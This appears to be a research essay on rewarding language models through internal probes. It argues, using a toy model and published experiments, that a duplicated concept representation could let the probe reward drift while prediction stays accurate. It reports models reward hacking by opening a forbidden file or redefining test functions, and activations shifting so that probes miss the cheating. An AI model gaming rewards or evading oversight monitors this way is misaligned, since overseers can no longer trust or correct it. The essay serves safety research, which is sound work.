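# Duplicated concept representations: how a reward read from inside a model could drift while its predictions stay accurate

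## A reward read from the model's own concept, and the argument that shared use protects it

Developers normally train an AI system by scoring its outputs. Some newer methods also score part of its internal computation. A network that has learned to predict text computes many intermediate variables, and one of them may represent whether a given statement is true. A simple function can turn that variable into a number, and training can then reward the network for making the number large. Developers hope this will teach the network to write true things, but training could change the variable without changing what the network writes.

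One defence of these methods is that the network also needs the variable to predict text, so training could not damage it without making those predictions worse. This assumes that the network holds only one version of the variable. It might hold two, one used for prediction and one for the reward. The one used for the reward could then change while the other stayed accurate.

### Activations, probes and rewards

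A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its prediction loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is high when the model is confident in a wrong token and close to zero when it is confident in the right one. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss.

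A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text between the input and the final probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which keep one long running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. If a middle layer computes that a statement is false, later layers can use that result only because something in the residual stream carries it forward.

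Here, a concept is a variable that the network computes internally and that an observer can read from its activations. The example throughout is "this statement is true", which could help with prediction. If a marked school test contains the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a correction probably follows. A network that represents the sentence as false will put more probability on the correction, so its loss will be lower.

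The usual instrument for reading a concept is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations:

q(h) = w · h + b

Here *h* is the residual stream at some layer, *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a truth probe. Its researchers took 1,600 examples, 400 from each of four datasets, recorded the activations at the last token of each statement, and fitted a logistic regression at every layer at least 40% of the way through the network. They kept a layer's probe only if it reached an AUC of 0.95 on its own training data. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one; guessing gives 0.5.)

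A high score of this kind shows that the information is present in the activations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but not that the model depends on that information when it makes decisions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, summarises this as "Decodability is not causality". This is a problem for the defence of internal rewards, which assumes that the model itself uses the representation from which the reward is read.

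A reward readout is the function that turns activations into a training reward, and here it is the truth probe. In reinforcement learning, the network writes several answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. With the probe included, the reward might be *r* = *r*(task) + β·*q*(*h*), where *q*(*h*) is the probe's score and β sets how much it counts. If the score is detached, it only affects how probable training makes each finished answer. With an attached score, the gradient also flows back through the probe into the model, so training directly adjusts the weights to produce activations that score higher.

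Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give the main reason to read a reward from inside a model. Probes can detect things like deception that are hard to see in outputs, and a reward based on them can favour a good internal process as well as a good result. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as reward signals to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review of July 2026, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original when it ran together with its probes. Goodfire read the reward in a frozen reference model, an earlier version of the network that training did not change, so changes inside the trained model could not directly alter how the reward was measured. The entanglement argument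 matters most when developers instead read the reward in the network they are training.

The risk is then drift, a change during training that makes a representation or a readout track its original concept less well. One can measure drift by keeping the probe fixed while the model changes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fitted probes on an unmodified model, then applied them without refitting to altered versions of it.

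### The argument from shared use

Forum discussions of lie detection raised the worry about drift before the current methods existed. They noted that a loss term on an internal feature pushes the model both away from the trait and toward representing the trait differently. For an attached score, the second change looks very easy. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post of March 2026, describes a hypothetical probe for reward hacking (gaming the reward without doing the task) whose score is used directly in the loss. The behaviour probably involves circuits throughout the model, but the probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can therefore lower the score almost immediately by rotating one representation slightly, long before it could rebuild the circuits.

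The entanglement argument says that some concepts resist this. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Prediction needs the concept. A network that could not tell true statements from false ones would predict text less well.
2. The reward readout reads the same representation that prediction uses.
3. So a change that makes this representation track truth less well also raises the prediction loss.
4. Training works to keep the prediction loss low.
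5. Training therefore leaves the representation intact, and the reward goes on tracking truth.

When the reward is read from the same representation that the model uses for prediction, distorting the concept also makes the model's predictions less accurate. The term for this in the literature on such rewards is capability entanglement.

Step 2 fails if the model has two representations of the concept. Call the second one a copy if it can change without the original changing. If the probe reads the copy and prediction uses the original, damage to the copy doesn't make predictions worse, so step 3 no longer follows. A well-fitted probe gives little support to step 2, because its accuracy shows only that truth can be read from the activations. If there are two representations of truth, fitting will put the probe's weights wherever they best separate the training statements. Even if there is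 only one, the probe's direction may differ from the direction along which activations change with the concept, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

The other steps have weaknesses. Step 1 says "needs", but a concept can be useful to a model without being necessary. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 pictures in which the background always matched the bird, so the model could have used the background alone to predict the label. When they penalised the model for relying on the background, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. With the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, even a newly fitted nonlinear probe could no longer recover the background well at the last layer. The model had lost a useful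 concept at that layer but could still do the task by using the birds themselves. Truth is presumably harder to replace than the background of a picture, but someone would have to show that.

Another weakness in the argument is that steps 3 to 5 show only that distorting the concept increases the prediction loss, while the conclusion suggests that training rules distortion out. If training minimises the prediction loss minus λ times the reward, it favours distortion whenever λ times the extra reward exceeds the extra loss. This is less likely when the concept is heavily used and more likely when λ is large. Reinforcement learning often drops the prediction loss and relies on a penalty for straying from the earlier model's output probabilities, which protects the concept only as far as those outputs depend on it. If the reward reads a separate copy of the concept that the predictions don't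 use, distorting that copy adds no prediction loss, whatever the value of λ.

The part of the argument that survives is that the danger depends on which features the training signal uses. A feature is harder for gradient descent to disguise when the network's own computation depends on it, because disguising it would hurt that computation. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a related argument about the "path of least resistance". If breaking the probe is the only way to do well on a task, the probe has to be very robust. If the network can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn. The post's guess is that rewarding a coding style this way would do less harm to later auditing than training against deception would, but it says such intuitions need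 testing.

### The exchange under Byrnes's post

In a February 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes discusses any training in which a tool for reading a model's internals, such as a linear probe, feeds into the model's loss or reward. He accepts the standard objection, which he quotes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He thinks the straightforward version for language models is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he also thinks the human brain does something similar without the most obvious failure, because its reward signals do not directly rewrite the beliefs they respond to. His example is compassion: people react to just believing that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to activity inside a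 learned model of the world.

A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the brain's reading technique may be very robust because an accurate model of what others feel is "USEFUL for many other aspects of life". This is the entanglement argument. The commenter added that researchers had not tried hard to give probes the same property, so that a model with readable activations would also do well in training.

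Byrnes replied that usefulness is irrelevant to this failure. If training routed around the reading technique, he wrote, there would still be an accurate model of other people's feelings, but "an accurate model that is invisible to the interpretability technique". Beliefs would work as before, but their connection to desires would be weak or missing. He suggested that some autistic adults learn to avoid the situations and cues that set off overwhelming innate social reactions, while still understanding perfectly well that another person is angry. The example illustrates how knowledge can remain intact after the reaction that used to depend on it has gone, but it is his own interpretation of human psychology and is not evidence of what gradient descent does to a transformer.

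Byrnes's reply seems right but incomplete. A concept's usefulness for prediction protects the concept, but the reward needs the link between the concept and the readout to be protected. The commenter accepted this point. However, the remark about readable activations and training performance contains a better idea than the one Byrnes rebutted, because it would require the link itself to be useful to the network. Byrnes also doesn't say where the surviving accurate model would sit or what the readout would be reading instead, so "invisible" could mean more than one thing.

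### Damage, a lost readout, or a drifting copy

Suppose the truth reward has gone wrong after some training. The concept may be damaged everywhere, so that no part of the network distinguishes true statements from false ones as well as before. If prediction needed the concept, the loss rises and developers have a warning. The entanglement argument addresses this kind of failure, and it is strong in this case.

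The probe's weights may also stop lining up with the concept while the network still has one accurate representation of it and still uses it. A comment in the discussion of *No, detached linear probes won't save us* gives an extreme case, in which every weight matrix that reads from the residual stream is multiplied by a matrix *A* and every one that writes to it by the inverse of *A*. This changes the feature directions but not the outputs, so a frozen probe reads the wrong direction. Milder versions occur in practice. When Fel and colleagues trained language models against reward hacking with an attached score, the original probe degraded badly, but a newly fitted linear probe recovered the concept.

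Their image experiments come even closer to Byrnes's invisible model. The team applied LEACE, which hides a concept from linear probes by making the average activations equal with and without it, at a middle layer. The AUC there fell to 0.44 for the original probe direction and 0.59 for a refitted linear probe, both near chance. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later, so the information was still present in a form that a weighted sum could not pick up. This shows that a network can carry a concept through a layer where linear probes cannot detect it. Because LEACE forced the change from outside, the result does not show how often a reward would cause it.

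In the remaining case, the network has two representations of truth. It uses one for prediction, and the reward is read from the other, which drifts. Given "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the network still predicts a correction, and its prediction loss is as low as before. But the second representation now scores the sentence as true, perhaps because it has started responding to a confident tone, so the false sentence receives a reward.

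Refitting the probe does not distinguish a single representation that has rotated from an untouched original beside a drifted copy, because a fresh probe can find an accurate truth concept in both cases. A commenter under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* sorted the results of training on probes into no shift, a shift that a refitted probe can follow, and a shift that it cannot. The scheme is sensible for continued monitoring, but it does not separate these two cases. In the rotated network, the old readout once read the variable that prediction depended on, whereas a copy could have been wrong from the start without making the predictions any worse.

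## How a copy lets the reward readout drift at no cost to prediction

The simple model below illustrates how far a copy would move when prediction does not use it, and how much that would degrade the reward. The model and its numbers are made up for illustration, and they leave out nearly everything about a real transformer.

### Two numbers that carry the same concept

Let s be the concept, +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false. The network holds two internal numbers that both carry it:

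h1 = s + m1

h2 = s + m2

The errors m1 and m2 start at zero, so h1 and h2 are both exactly right at first. Prediction uses only h1, and its loss is ½m1². The reward readout is a linear probe, c1·h1 + c2·h2, with fixed weights that add up to 1. The probe is also exactly right at first for any such weights, so fitting it on an untouched model gives no reason to avoid h2.

Training tries to lower the prediction loss and raise the readout. Leaving out the terms in s, which training cannot change, it minimises

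½m1² − λ(c1·m1 + c2·m2)

where λ is the strength of the reward's push on the activations, most simply through an attached score. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the change is continuous, the two errors move at these speeds:

speed of m1 = λc1 − m1

speed of m2 = λc2

As m1 grows, the prediction term in its equation opposes that growth more strongly, and m1 settles at λc1. The equation for m2 has no such term, so m2 keeps changing at the same rate for as long as training lasts.

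With λ = 0.1 and all the weight on h1, the readout rises by 0.1 and stops, at a prediction loss of 0.005. A false statement that used to score −1 now scores −0.9. The entanglement argument works in this case because the distortion stays small.

If a tenth of the weight moves to h2, so that c1 = 0.9 and c2 = 0.1, the shared part stops at m1 = 0.09, with a prediction loss of 0.004. After 1,000 time units, m2 has reached 10 and the readout has risen by 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.08. The false statement now scores +0.08, on the side of zero that used to mean "true". The prediction loss is slightly lower than before because less of the reward's push falls on h1, so a developer who watched only the loss would think this run was healthier.

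| Weight on h1, h2 | Prediction loss | m2 after 1,000 time units | Rise in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.004 | 10 | 1.08 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001 | 50 | 25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For comparison, raising the readout by 1.08 through h1 alone would need a prediction loss of about 0.58, more than 140 times as much.

The drift goes on forever only because nothing restrains m2. With a penalty of ½μm2², m2 stops at λc2/μ. It stops at 1 when μ = 0.01, a hundredth of the strength with which prediction restrains m1, and the readout rises by about 0.18 in total. When μ = 0.001, m2 stops at 10.

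Whether the drift raises the prediction loss depends on where the penalty comes from. If it is a general penalty on large weights, the loss stays at 0.004. If the penalty exists because prediction uses h2 a little, the drift eventually raises the loss, by 0.05 for μ = 0.001. A representation that prediction uses weakly drifts further than one it uses heavily, but the drift does eventually raise the loss, which never happens if prediction doesn't use the representation at all.

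This argument assumes that m2 can change while m1 stays the same. In a real network, the same weights may help compute both numbers, in which case changing h2 would also change h1 and reduce predictive accuracy. How independent the two representations are depends on the particular network and cannot be derived from the arithmetic.

### From a shifted score to a meaningless one

So far m2 is the same for every statement, which is a fairly mild drift. Adding 10 to every value of h2 leaves true statements ranked above false ones. The change would not affect some training methods. In the reward-hacking experiments of Fel and colleagues, each attempt's probe score counted only relative to the others in a group of 32, so a constant added to all of them would cancel out.

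An offset does matter when there is a fixed threshold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this in Llama 3 8B Instruct fine-tuned against a frozen harmfulness probe. Over the first five fine-tuning steps, the model's activations shifted across the probe's fixed boundary. When the researchers kept refitting the probe instead, the probe's direction rotated. These results are evidence that such offsets occur, but they don't show that the model held a copy.

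The worse case is a copy that starts to respond to something else. Let *t* measure how confident a statement sounds, independent of whether it is true, and suppose that the copy becomes

h2 = s + q·t

where q is just a number that sets how much tone has leaked in. If s and *t* both have a variance of 1, the correlation between h2 and s is 1/√(1 + q²). That is 1 when q = 0, 0.71 when q = 1 and 0.32 when q = 3.

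At q = 3, a confident false statement (s = −1, *t* = +1) gets an h2 of +2, and a hesitant true one (s = +1, *t* = −1) gets −2. If *t* follows a bell curve, h2 ranks a random true statement above a random false one about 68% of the time, down from 100%. h1 still tracks truth exactly, and the prediction loss is unchanged.

Two things make this less serious. First, the figure of 0.32 is for h2 itself, so it describes the reward only if the readout uses h2 alone. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the readout's correlation with truth is still 0.96 at q = 3 and falls to 0.32 only at q = 30. Second, the prediction loss allows q to grow but does not make it grow. A push towards higher scores will raise q only if *t* tends to be positive on the training texts, because otherwise the extra reward from confident statements and the lost reward from hesitant ones cancel.

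In real models, a readout can end up negatively correlated with what it is meant to measure. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a gradient through a harmfulness probe. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Newly fitted probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across layers, though this too could have happened without a copy.

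### What prediction leaves free

Prediction constrains only the directions it depends on, and the two-number model is a small case of this. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) write out the general point for a network whose last layer multiplies a vector of activations h by a matrix W. Any h is the sum of a part that W maps to zero and a part that determines the output. The prediction, and therefore the loss, depends only on the second part, while a fixed probe generally depends on both.

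Their image networks have a large unread part. One has 192 activations and 100 outputs, so at least 92 directions have no effect on its answer. The unread part also changes during training. In a network that estimates which way surfaces face, a nonlinear measure of how well the unread part tracked the finished model's errors rose from 0.009 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase is tiny, and the linear version of the measure hardly changed, but it occurred in directions where the loss supplies no gradient.

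Training for accurate prediction limits drift in the reward readout only to the extent that the readout's weights overlap with the weights that prediction uses. Suppose prediction reads the average of h1 and h2, and the readout still has weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Changing either number alone would change the average, but training can raise h1 and lower h2 by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged and raises the readout. At λ = 0.1, the readout rises 32 times as fast as it did when prediction read h1 alone. To prevent this drift, prediction must use every representation that the reward reads and combine them in the same proportions as the readout does.

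Language models usually have many more possible tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so their last layer may leave no direction completely unread, though it may read many only faintly. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that the stream can hold large variation as long as it barely interferes with the directions that decide the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of activation space does not affect the outputs. This estimate treats the map from activations to outputs as linear, but the later layers of a transformer are not linear, so a large enough movement in one of these directions might still affect the output.

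*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) uses a threshold to identify the input directions that barely affect an individual weight matrix's output, because exact zeros are fragile in trained weights. It proposes that this insensitivity explains massive activations, a handful of residual stream coordinates with values in the hundreds or thousands. If that is right, transformers already write very large values in directions that later components hardly read. A small μ in the toy model is then more realistic than μ = 0, and a copy would drift a long way before the loss changed noticeably.

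A network's representations also drift along free directions when no reward is involved. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for any lasting change in internal activity while performance stays steady. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) studied the random movement caused by training noise. They found that movement that worsens the loss stays bounded because training corrects it, while movement that leaves the loss unchanged is a random walk. The random walk was slower for inputs that appeared more often.

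Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found the same pattern in several other small networks. One network, with 50 inputs and 30 outputs, continued training long after it converged. It kept extracting the same information from its inputs, but its response to any particular input gradually stopped resembling its earlier response. The drift was faster when the inputs varied more in ways irrelevant to the task.

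These results support the division between a restrained m1 and an unrestrained m2. They are weaker evidence about the speed of drift, because the distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of time, while the distance covered under the two-number model's constant push grows in proportion to time. Over a long run, a steady reward would therefore carry a copy much further than noise does.

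### A probe that points away from its concept

In the two-number model, raising s by one changes the activations by (1, 1), so any weights that add up to 1 read s exactly while h1 and h2 agree. The weights (5, −4) do this, because 5s − 4s = s, but they lie at about 84° to (1, 1), nearly a right angle, and magnify any disagreement between the two numbers. If prediction read only h1 and λ were 0.1, the readout would rise by 1.6 per time unit with these weights, compared with 0.001 for the weights (0.9, 0.1).

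Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this can happen with a very large number of features. In their framework, every feature has a representation vector, which the network adds to its activations in proportion to the feature's value, and a probe vector, which recovers the value as a weighted sum of the activations to within an error ε. For accurate readings, the dot product of a feature's two vectors has to be close to 1 and its probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the representations of the other features, but the feature's two vectors need not point the same way.

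The proof builds an example from a set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one per feature, each used as both representation and probe. It then adds one long vector to every representation and another long vector, nearly at right angles to the first, to every probe. The added vectors contribute almost nothing to the inner products between probes and representations, so the readings stay accurate, but they largely determine the directions of both. If the added vectors have length 3, the cosine between a feature's representation and its probe is about 0.1, again an angle of roughly 84°. Longer added vectors can bring the angle as close to 90° as one likes.

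How far a feature's representation vector and probe vector can point apart depends on their lengths. For features with values between −1 and 1, if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, the cosine between the two must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and a very small error ε, the vectors must coincide almost exactly. In the example with additions of length 3, the vectors are about 3.2 long and the bound is about 0.1, so the construction's cosine is about as low as the bound allows.

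This means the score can drift without a second representation of the concept. The long vector inside the probe doesn't affect the score as long as the network writes nothing along it. If training makes the network write along that vector, and prediction doesn't use that direction, the score changes even though the concept's own representation does not. The theorem shows only that such an arrangement is possible. Common ways of fitting a probe penalise large weights, which makes a long vector less likely.

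The gap between the two directions also appears in trained models, though in a milder form. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to give less harmful answers, with the reward read in a frozen reference model. The direction separating average activations on harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. Although this was a single training run, it suggests that how far a representation has rotated is a poor guide to whether an old readout still works.

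### When a network builds a second encoding

The toy model starts with two representations, whereas Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear model in which the second appears during training. An encoder turns the inputs into a hidden vector, and a linear head turns that vector into a prediction. One input is a concept that helps with the task but that the developers don't want the model to use. They block it by projecting out the directions that carry it, so that the head receives nothing along them, and then continue training with this projection fixed.

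The analysis assumes that the inputs are standardised, that the model has converged before the projection, and that the encoder gives each input its own hidden direction, with all directions equal in length and at right angles to one another. The last assumption is needed because a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights and predicts a single number would map all inputs onto the same hidden direction, leaving the concept no direction of its own to remove.

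After the projection, the encoder's weights for the concept change at a speed of

−(Pw) · E(δ·x)

Here x is the concept, δ is the prediction error on each example, E is an average over examples, and Pw is the part of the head's weights that remains after the projection. A new encoding grows when Pw is non-zero and the errors correlate with the concept. In a converged model with no projection, that correlation is zero and nothing grows. The projection makes the correlation non-zero by removing the concept's contribution to the predictions. Growth therefore begins with the first step, and it is faster for a concept that was more useful. The new encoding forms along Pw, the direction the head already uses for the other inputs.

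The old encoding receives no gradient, so it stays as it was. The network then has two encodings of the same concept, and prediction uses only the new one, though the old one is still accurate. A probe placed before the projection could still read the old one. As with h2, if a reward changed the old encoding, the task loss would not counteract the change.

If training continues to convergence, the model returns to its original reliance on the concept. Stopping earlier can prevent a full return when the other inputs partly predict the concept. The model first recovers quickly by relying more on those inputs while it rebuilds some of the concept, then shifts its reliance back to the concept. In a simplified solution with a correlation of 0.95, this second phase is 39 times slower. Stopping between the two phases leaves 53% of the original reliance, with about 2% of the loss caused by the projection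 remaining. If the other inputs did not predict the concept at all, the model would have 86% of its original reliance when it reached the same loss.

Fel and colleagues connect this to a language-model experiment on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They penalised reliance on a sycophancy direction during preference training. The original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. Part of the concept had apparently moved outside the direction they penalised.

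The result holds in a weaker form for residual networks. Every layer below the projection receives a signal to rebuild the concept, but only the last of these layers has output weights that stay exactly frozen along the blocked directions. An idle encoding in a transformer could therefore shift as a side effect of other learning. In a small nonlinear network where the researchers kept recomputing the projection, the concept could also survive in a nonlinear form, as it did in their image experiments.

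In all these cases, the pressure comes from task loss that the intervention withholds. A truth reward withholds none, so prediction keeps its own representation of truth, its errors stay uncorrelated with truth, and the equation above gives a growth rate of zero. The reward could drift freely, as in the two-number model, only if the network already held a copy or the reward itself built one.

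## What pushes the copy away during training

A copy that prediction doesn't use is free to move, but something still has to push it. Whether a reward does so depends on how it reaches the weights. Two developers could use the same probe at the same layer, but if they use the gradient of the score differently, one could push on the copy at every step while the other hardly affects it.

### Two ways to raise a score

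Suppose a network writes an answer y, and π(y) is the probability that it writes that answer. A probe scores the answer from the activations that the network computes while processing it. Call this score q(y). The average score over everything the network might write is

J = Σ π(y) · q(y)

Both factors depend on the network's weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ q(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇q(y)

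where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over answers that the network samples, and training can estimate them from a batch:

∇J = E[q(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇q(y)]

Fel and colleagues derive the same result for a penalty that adds up a score at every token and gives later tokens less weight.

The left-hand average is the policy-gradient term, which holds the score of each answer fixed and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The right-hand average is the attached term, which holds the answers fixed and changes the activations so that the same answers score higher.

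Suppose the network names Canberra as Australia's capital half the time, scoring +1, and Sydney the other half, scoring −1, so the average score is 0. The policy-gradient term can raise the average to +1 at most, by making the network always answer "Canberra". The attached term has no such limit. If it adds 10 to the score of both answers, the average rises to 10, but the network still answers "Sydney" half the time.

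For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's weights. The attached term therefore adjusts the weights that feed into the probed layer, which pushes the activations along the probe's direction on every sampled text, whether or not any later layer uses them.

### Which scores push on a copy

With an attached score, training always exerts a directed push on any copy that the probe reads. This is the constant push in the two-number model, and it is proportional to the probe's weight on the copy.

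The policy-gradient term can strengthen this push. Suppose the copy has begun to respond to a confident tone, so confident answers score higher. The policy-gradient term then makes such answers more probable. If the sampled answers sound confident on average, the attached term makes the copy respond more strongly to confidence, which further increases the reward for it. This effect grows as the answers become more confident.

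When developers detach the score but still compute it on the live model, the attached term disappears. The policy-gradient term remains, but it doesn't move a weight that affects only the copy if the network's output doesn't depend on the copy. Changing such a weight leaves the probability of every answer the same, so ∇log π(y) is zero for it. A detached score therefore exerts no directed push on a fully separate copy, even if moving the copy would greatly raise the reward.

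The policy gradient strengthens the choice of one answer over another, rather than everything that earns reward. All the answers in a batch come from the same weights, so comparing them can't show that a different copy would have earned more. Developers could bring back pressure on the copy to drift, for example by training several versions and keeping the one with the best probe score, which might be the one whose copy has drifted furthest. Fel and colleagues mention a similar indirect pressure, which arises when developers adjust rewards or training settings after noticing reward hacking.

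A copy can also move indirectly when the score is detached. Some weights may help compute both the copy and the output, so training the output may shift the copy in either direction. The output may also depend slightly on the copy, or training noise may make the copy drift. Detaching the score does not freeze the probe's input, so any such drift affects the next batch of rewards. The policy-gradient term then reinforces answers that score highly on the drifted copy.

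If the score is read from a frozen reference model, it depends only on the text, so ∇q(y) is exactly zero for every weight being trained. Nothing pushes the trained network's own copy towards a higher score. If that copy moves for some other reason, the reward doesn't change, but training can still produce text that the frozen model scores wrongly.

### The Countdown experiment

Fel and colleagues compared attached and detached scores in an environment called Countdown. The language model Qwen3.5-9B reads some numbers from a file and combines them into an arithmetic expression that should equal a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. The target itself is in a second file, which the model is instructed not to open. The reward is 1 for a correct answer on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, and 0 for failure. The model can get the full reward by opening the forbidden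 file, or honestly, by learning that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

The team trained the model for 150 updates with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares answers within a group. Each update used 512 runs of the task in groups of 32. A linear probe at layer 19 measured signs that the model was opening the forbidden file. Each run's score was the probe's highest value at any token, standardised within the group, and training subtracted up to 0.4 times this score from the reward. The team also tried taking the score from a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the trained model and not an earlier version of it.

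Without a penalty, the share of runs that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. Every probe penalty, attached or not, nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates. The share of honest solutions eventually reached 0.96 to 0.98, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have had no reason to worry about the attached runs.

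To see how training had changed the network, the researchers took text that the untrained model had written, ran it through each later version and applied the original probe. Because the text was fixed, any change in the readings came from the network. With an attached score, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57. (Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, so guessing gives 0.5.) In the other probe-penalty runs it was still between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 on every version they tested.

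The refitted probe also turned away from the original one. After 150 updates, the angle between them was 58° (cosine 0.53) with an attached score and about 41° to 49° (cosine 0.75 to 0.65) without a gradient through the score. The network's average activation changed much less, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.97 in all of these runs.

The attached score lowered the original probe's accuracy the most, as the derivation predicts. But the refitted probe also rotated a long way in the runs that used the separate frozen model, where no gradient could push the trained network's activations along the probe, so most of the rotation happens without such a push. The attached score added between 9° and 17° of rotation but lowered the original probe's accuracy by about 30 points. As in the team's harmfulness experiment, the angle was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy.

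Part of the fall to 0.57 could be a uniform offset in the scores, since balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold. But there is reason to expect more than an offset. The score is a maximum over tokens, so the attached gradient passes only through the highest-scoring token in each run. In a run that cheats, this is probably the token where the model opens the forbidden file, so the push would be strongest on the activations the probe should detect.

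### Drift without a gradient through the score

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found substantial drift with a detached score. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. When a probe at layer 22 of 36 flagged a response, training subtracted a fixed penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. Even if it were attached, a yes-or-no penalty would send almost no gradient back into the activations, because small changes in the score usually leave the penalty unchanged.

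They measured drift as the change in probe score from the original model to the trained one on the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). At first the model got past the probe by writing kinds of cheating code that the probe had always tended to miss. Its activations shifted only after cheating had become common, though still within the first 200 of 400 steps.

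If a penalty that acts only through the outputs changes the activations on a fixed text, a likely reason is that the outputs depend on those activations. Suppose layer 22 carries a variable that makes cheating code more probable and also raises the probe's score. Training can make flagged code less probable by reducing this variable, and the probe's score then falls on any given text. This would be drift in a representation that the network uses, and a copy with no effect on the output couldn't drift in this way.

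Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. The drift disappeared when the researchers dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. A penalty makes flagged responses less probable by changing the activations on them, and dropping the responses removes this part of the gradient.

But the drift was also surprisingly local. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five layers and found strong drift at layer 22, weaker drift at layer 18 and none at layer 9, while the scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. If later layers simply received the altered variable from layer 22, their scores should have fallen too. There is no obvious reason the policy-gradient term would act specifically on the layer a probe reads, so shared use is at best an incomplete explanation.

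Stronger penalties tended to produce more drift, although the correlation was only −0.24. In some runs the penalty dominated so much that training settled on worthless answers, such as a program that just returned its input. That program received a probe score of 0.03, and the trained model's score for it was 0.65 lower than the original model's. With the strongest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed this way.

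Drift also occurred in a run where the model never learned to cheat. The probe's threshold was more sensitive in this run. In a held-out test, it caught 88% of cheating responses but also flagged about 40% of the others. Early in training, the probe flagged around 60% of responses. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average drift had reached −0.2. The drift made the probe more accurate on the training responses, since every flag had been a false alarm. But if the same shift lowers the scores of cheating code, the probe will miss more of it later, so training can damage the readout even if the model never cheats during it.

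Several differences could explain why the detached runs in Countdown lost less. The Countdown probe was linear, and the researchers fitted it to the forbidden action in the same environment. Wong and colleagues' probe was a small neural network with an attention layer, fitted mostly to examples of deception and sycophancy from other settings. They also trained for longer, 400 steps, and in most runs the cheating continued and kept being penalized. In Countdown, the cheating had nearly stopped after ten updates, and the penalty vanished in any group whose runs had all earned the same reward.

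A probe fitted to the right behaviour did not reliably solve the problem. The team fitted one to responses from three earlier runs, and when they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, there was no drift. With different random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data, the average drift was −0.32, even though the probe still suppressed cheating. With three seeds in one group and seven in the other, this difference is hard to interpret.

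### Two measurements that found little change

In other measurements, concept directions barely moved. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, with and without permission to rewrite the tests. They then found directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. For each concept, they wrote 60 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in that concept and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs. The directions had a cosine of at least 0.99 with those of the original model, even after the model had learned to cheat.

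However, that training didn't reward or penalise scores along these directions, so neither term of the probe's gradient was present. The sentences were also unrelated to programming. The result is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a concept's direction almost unchanged, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward depends on that direction.

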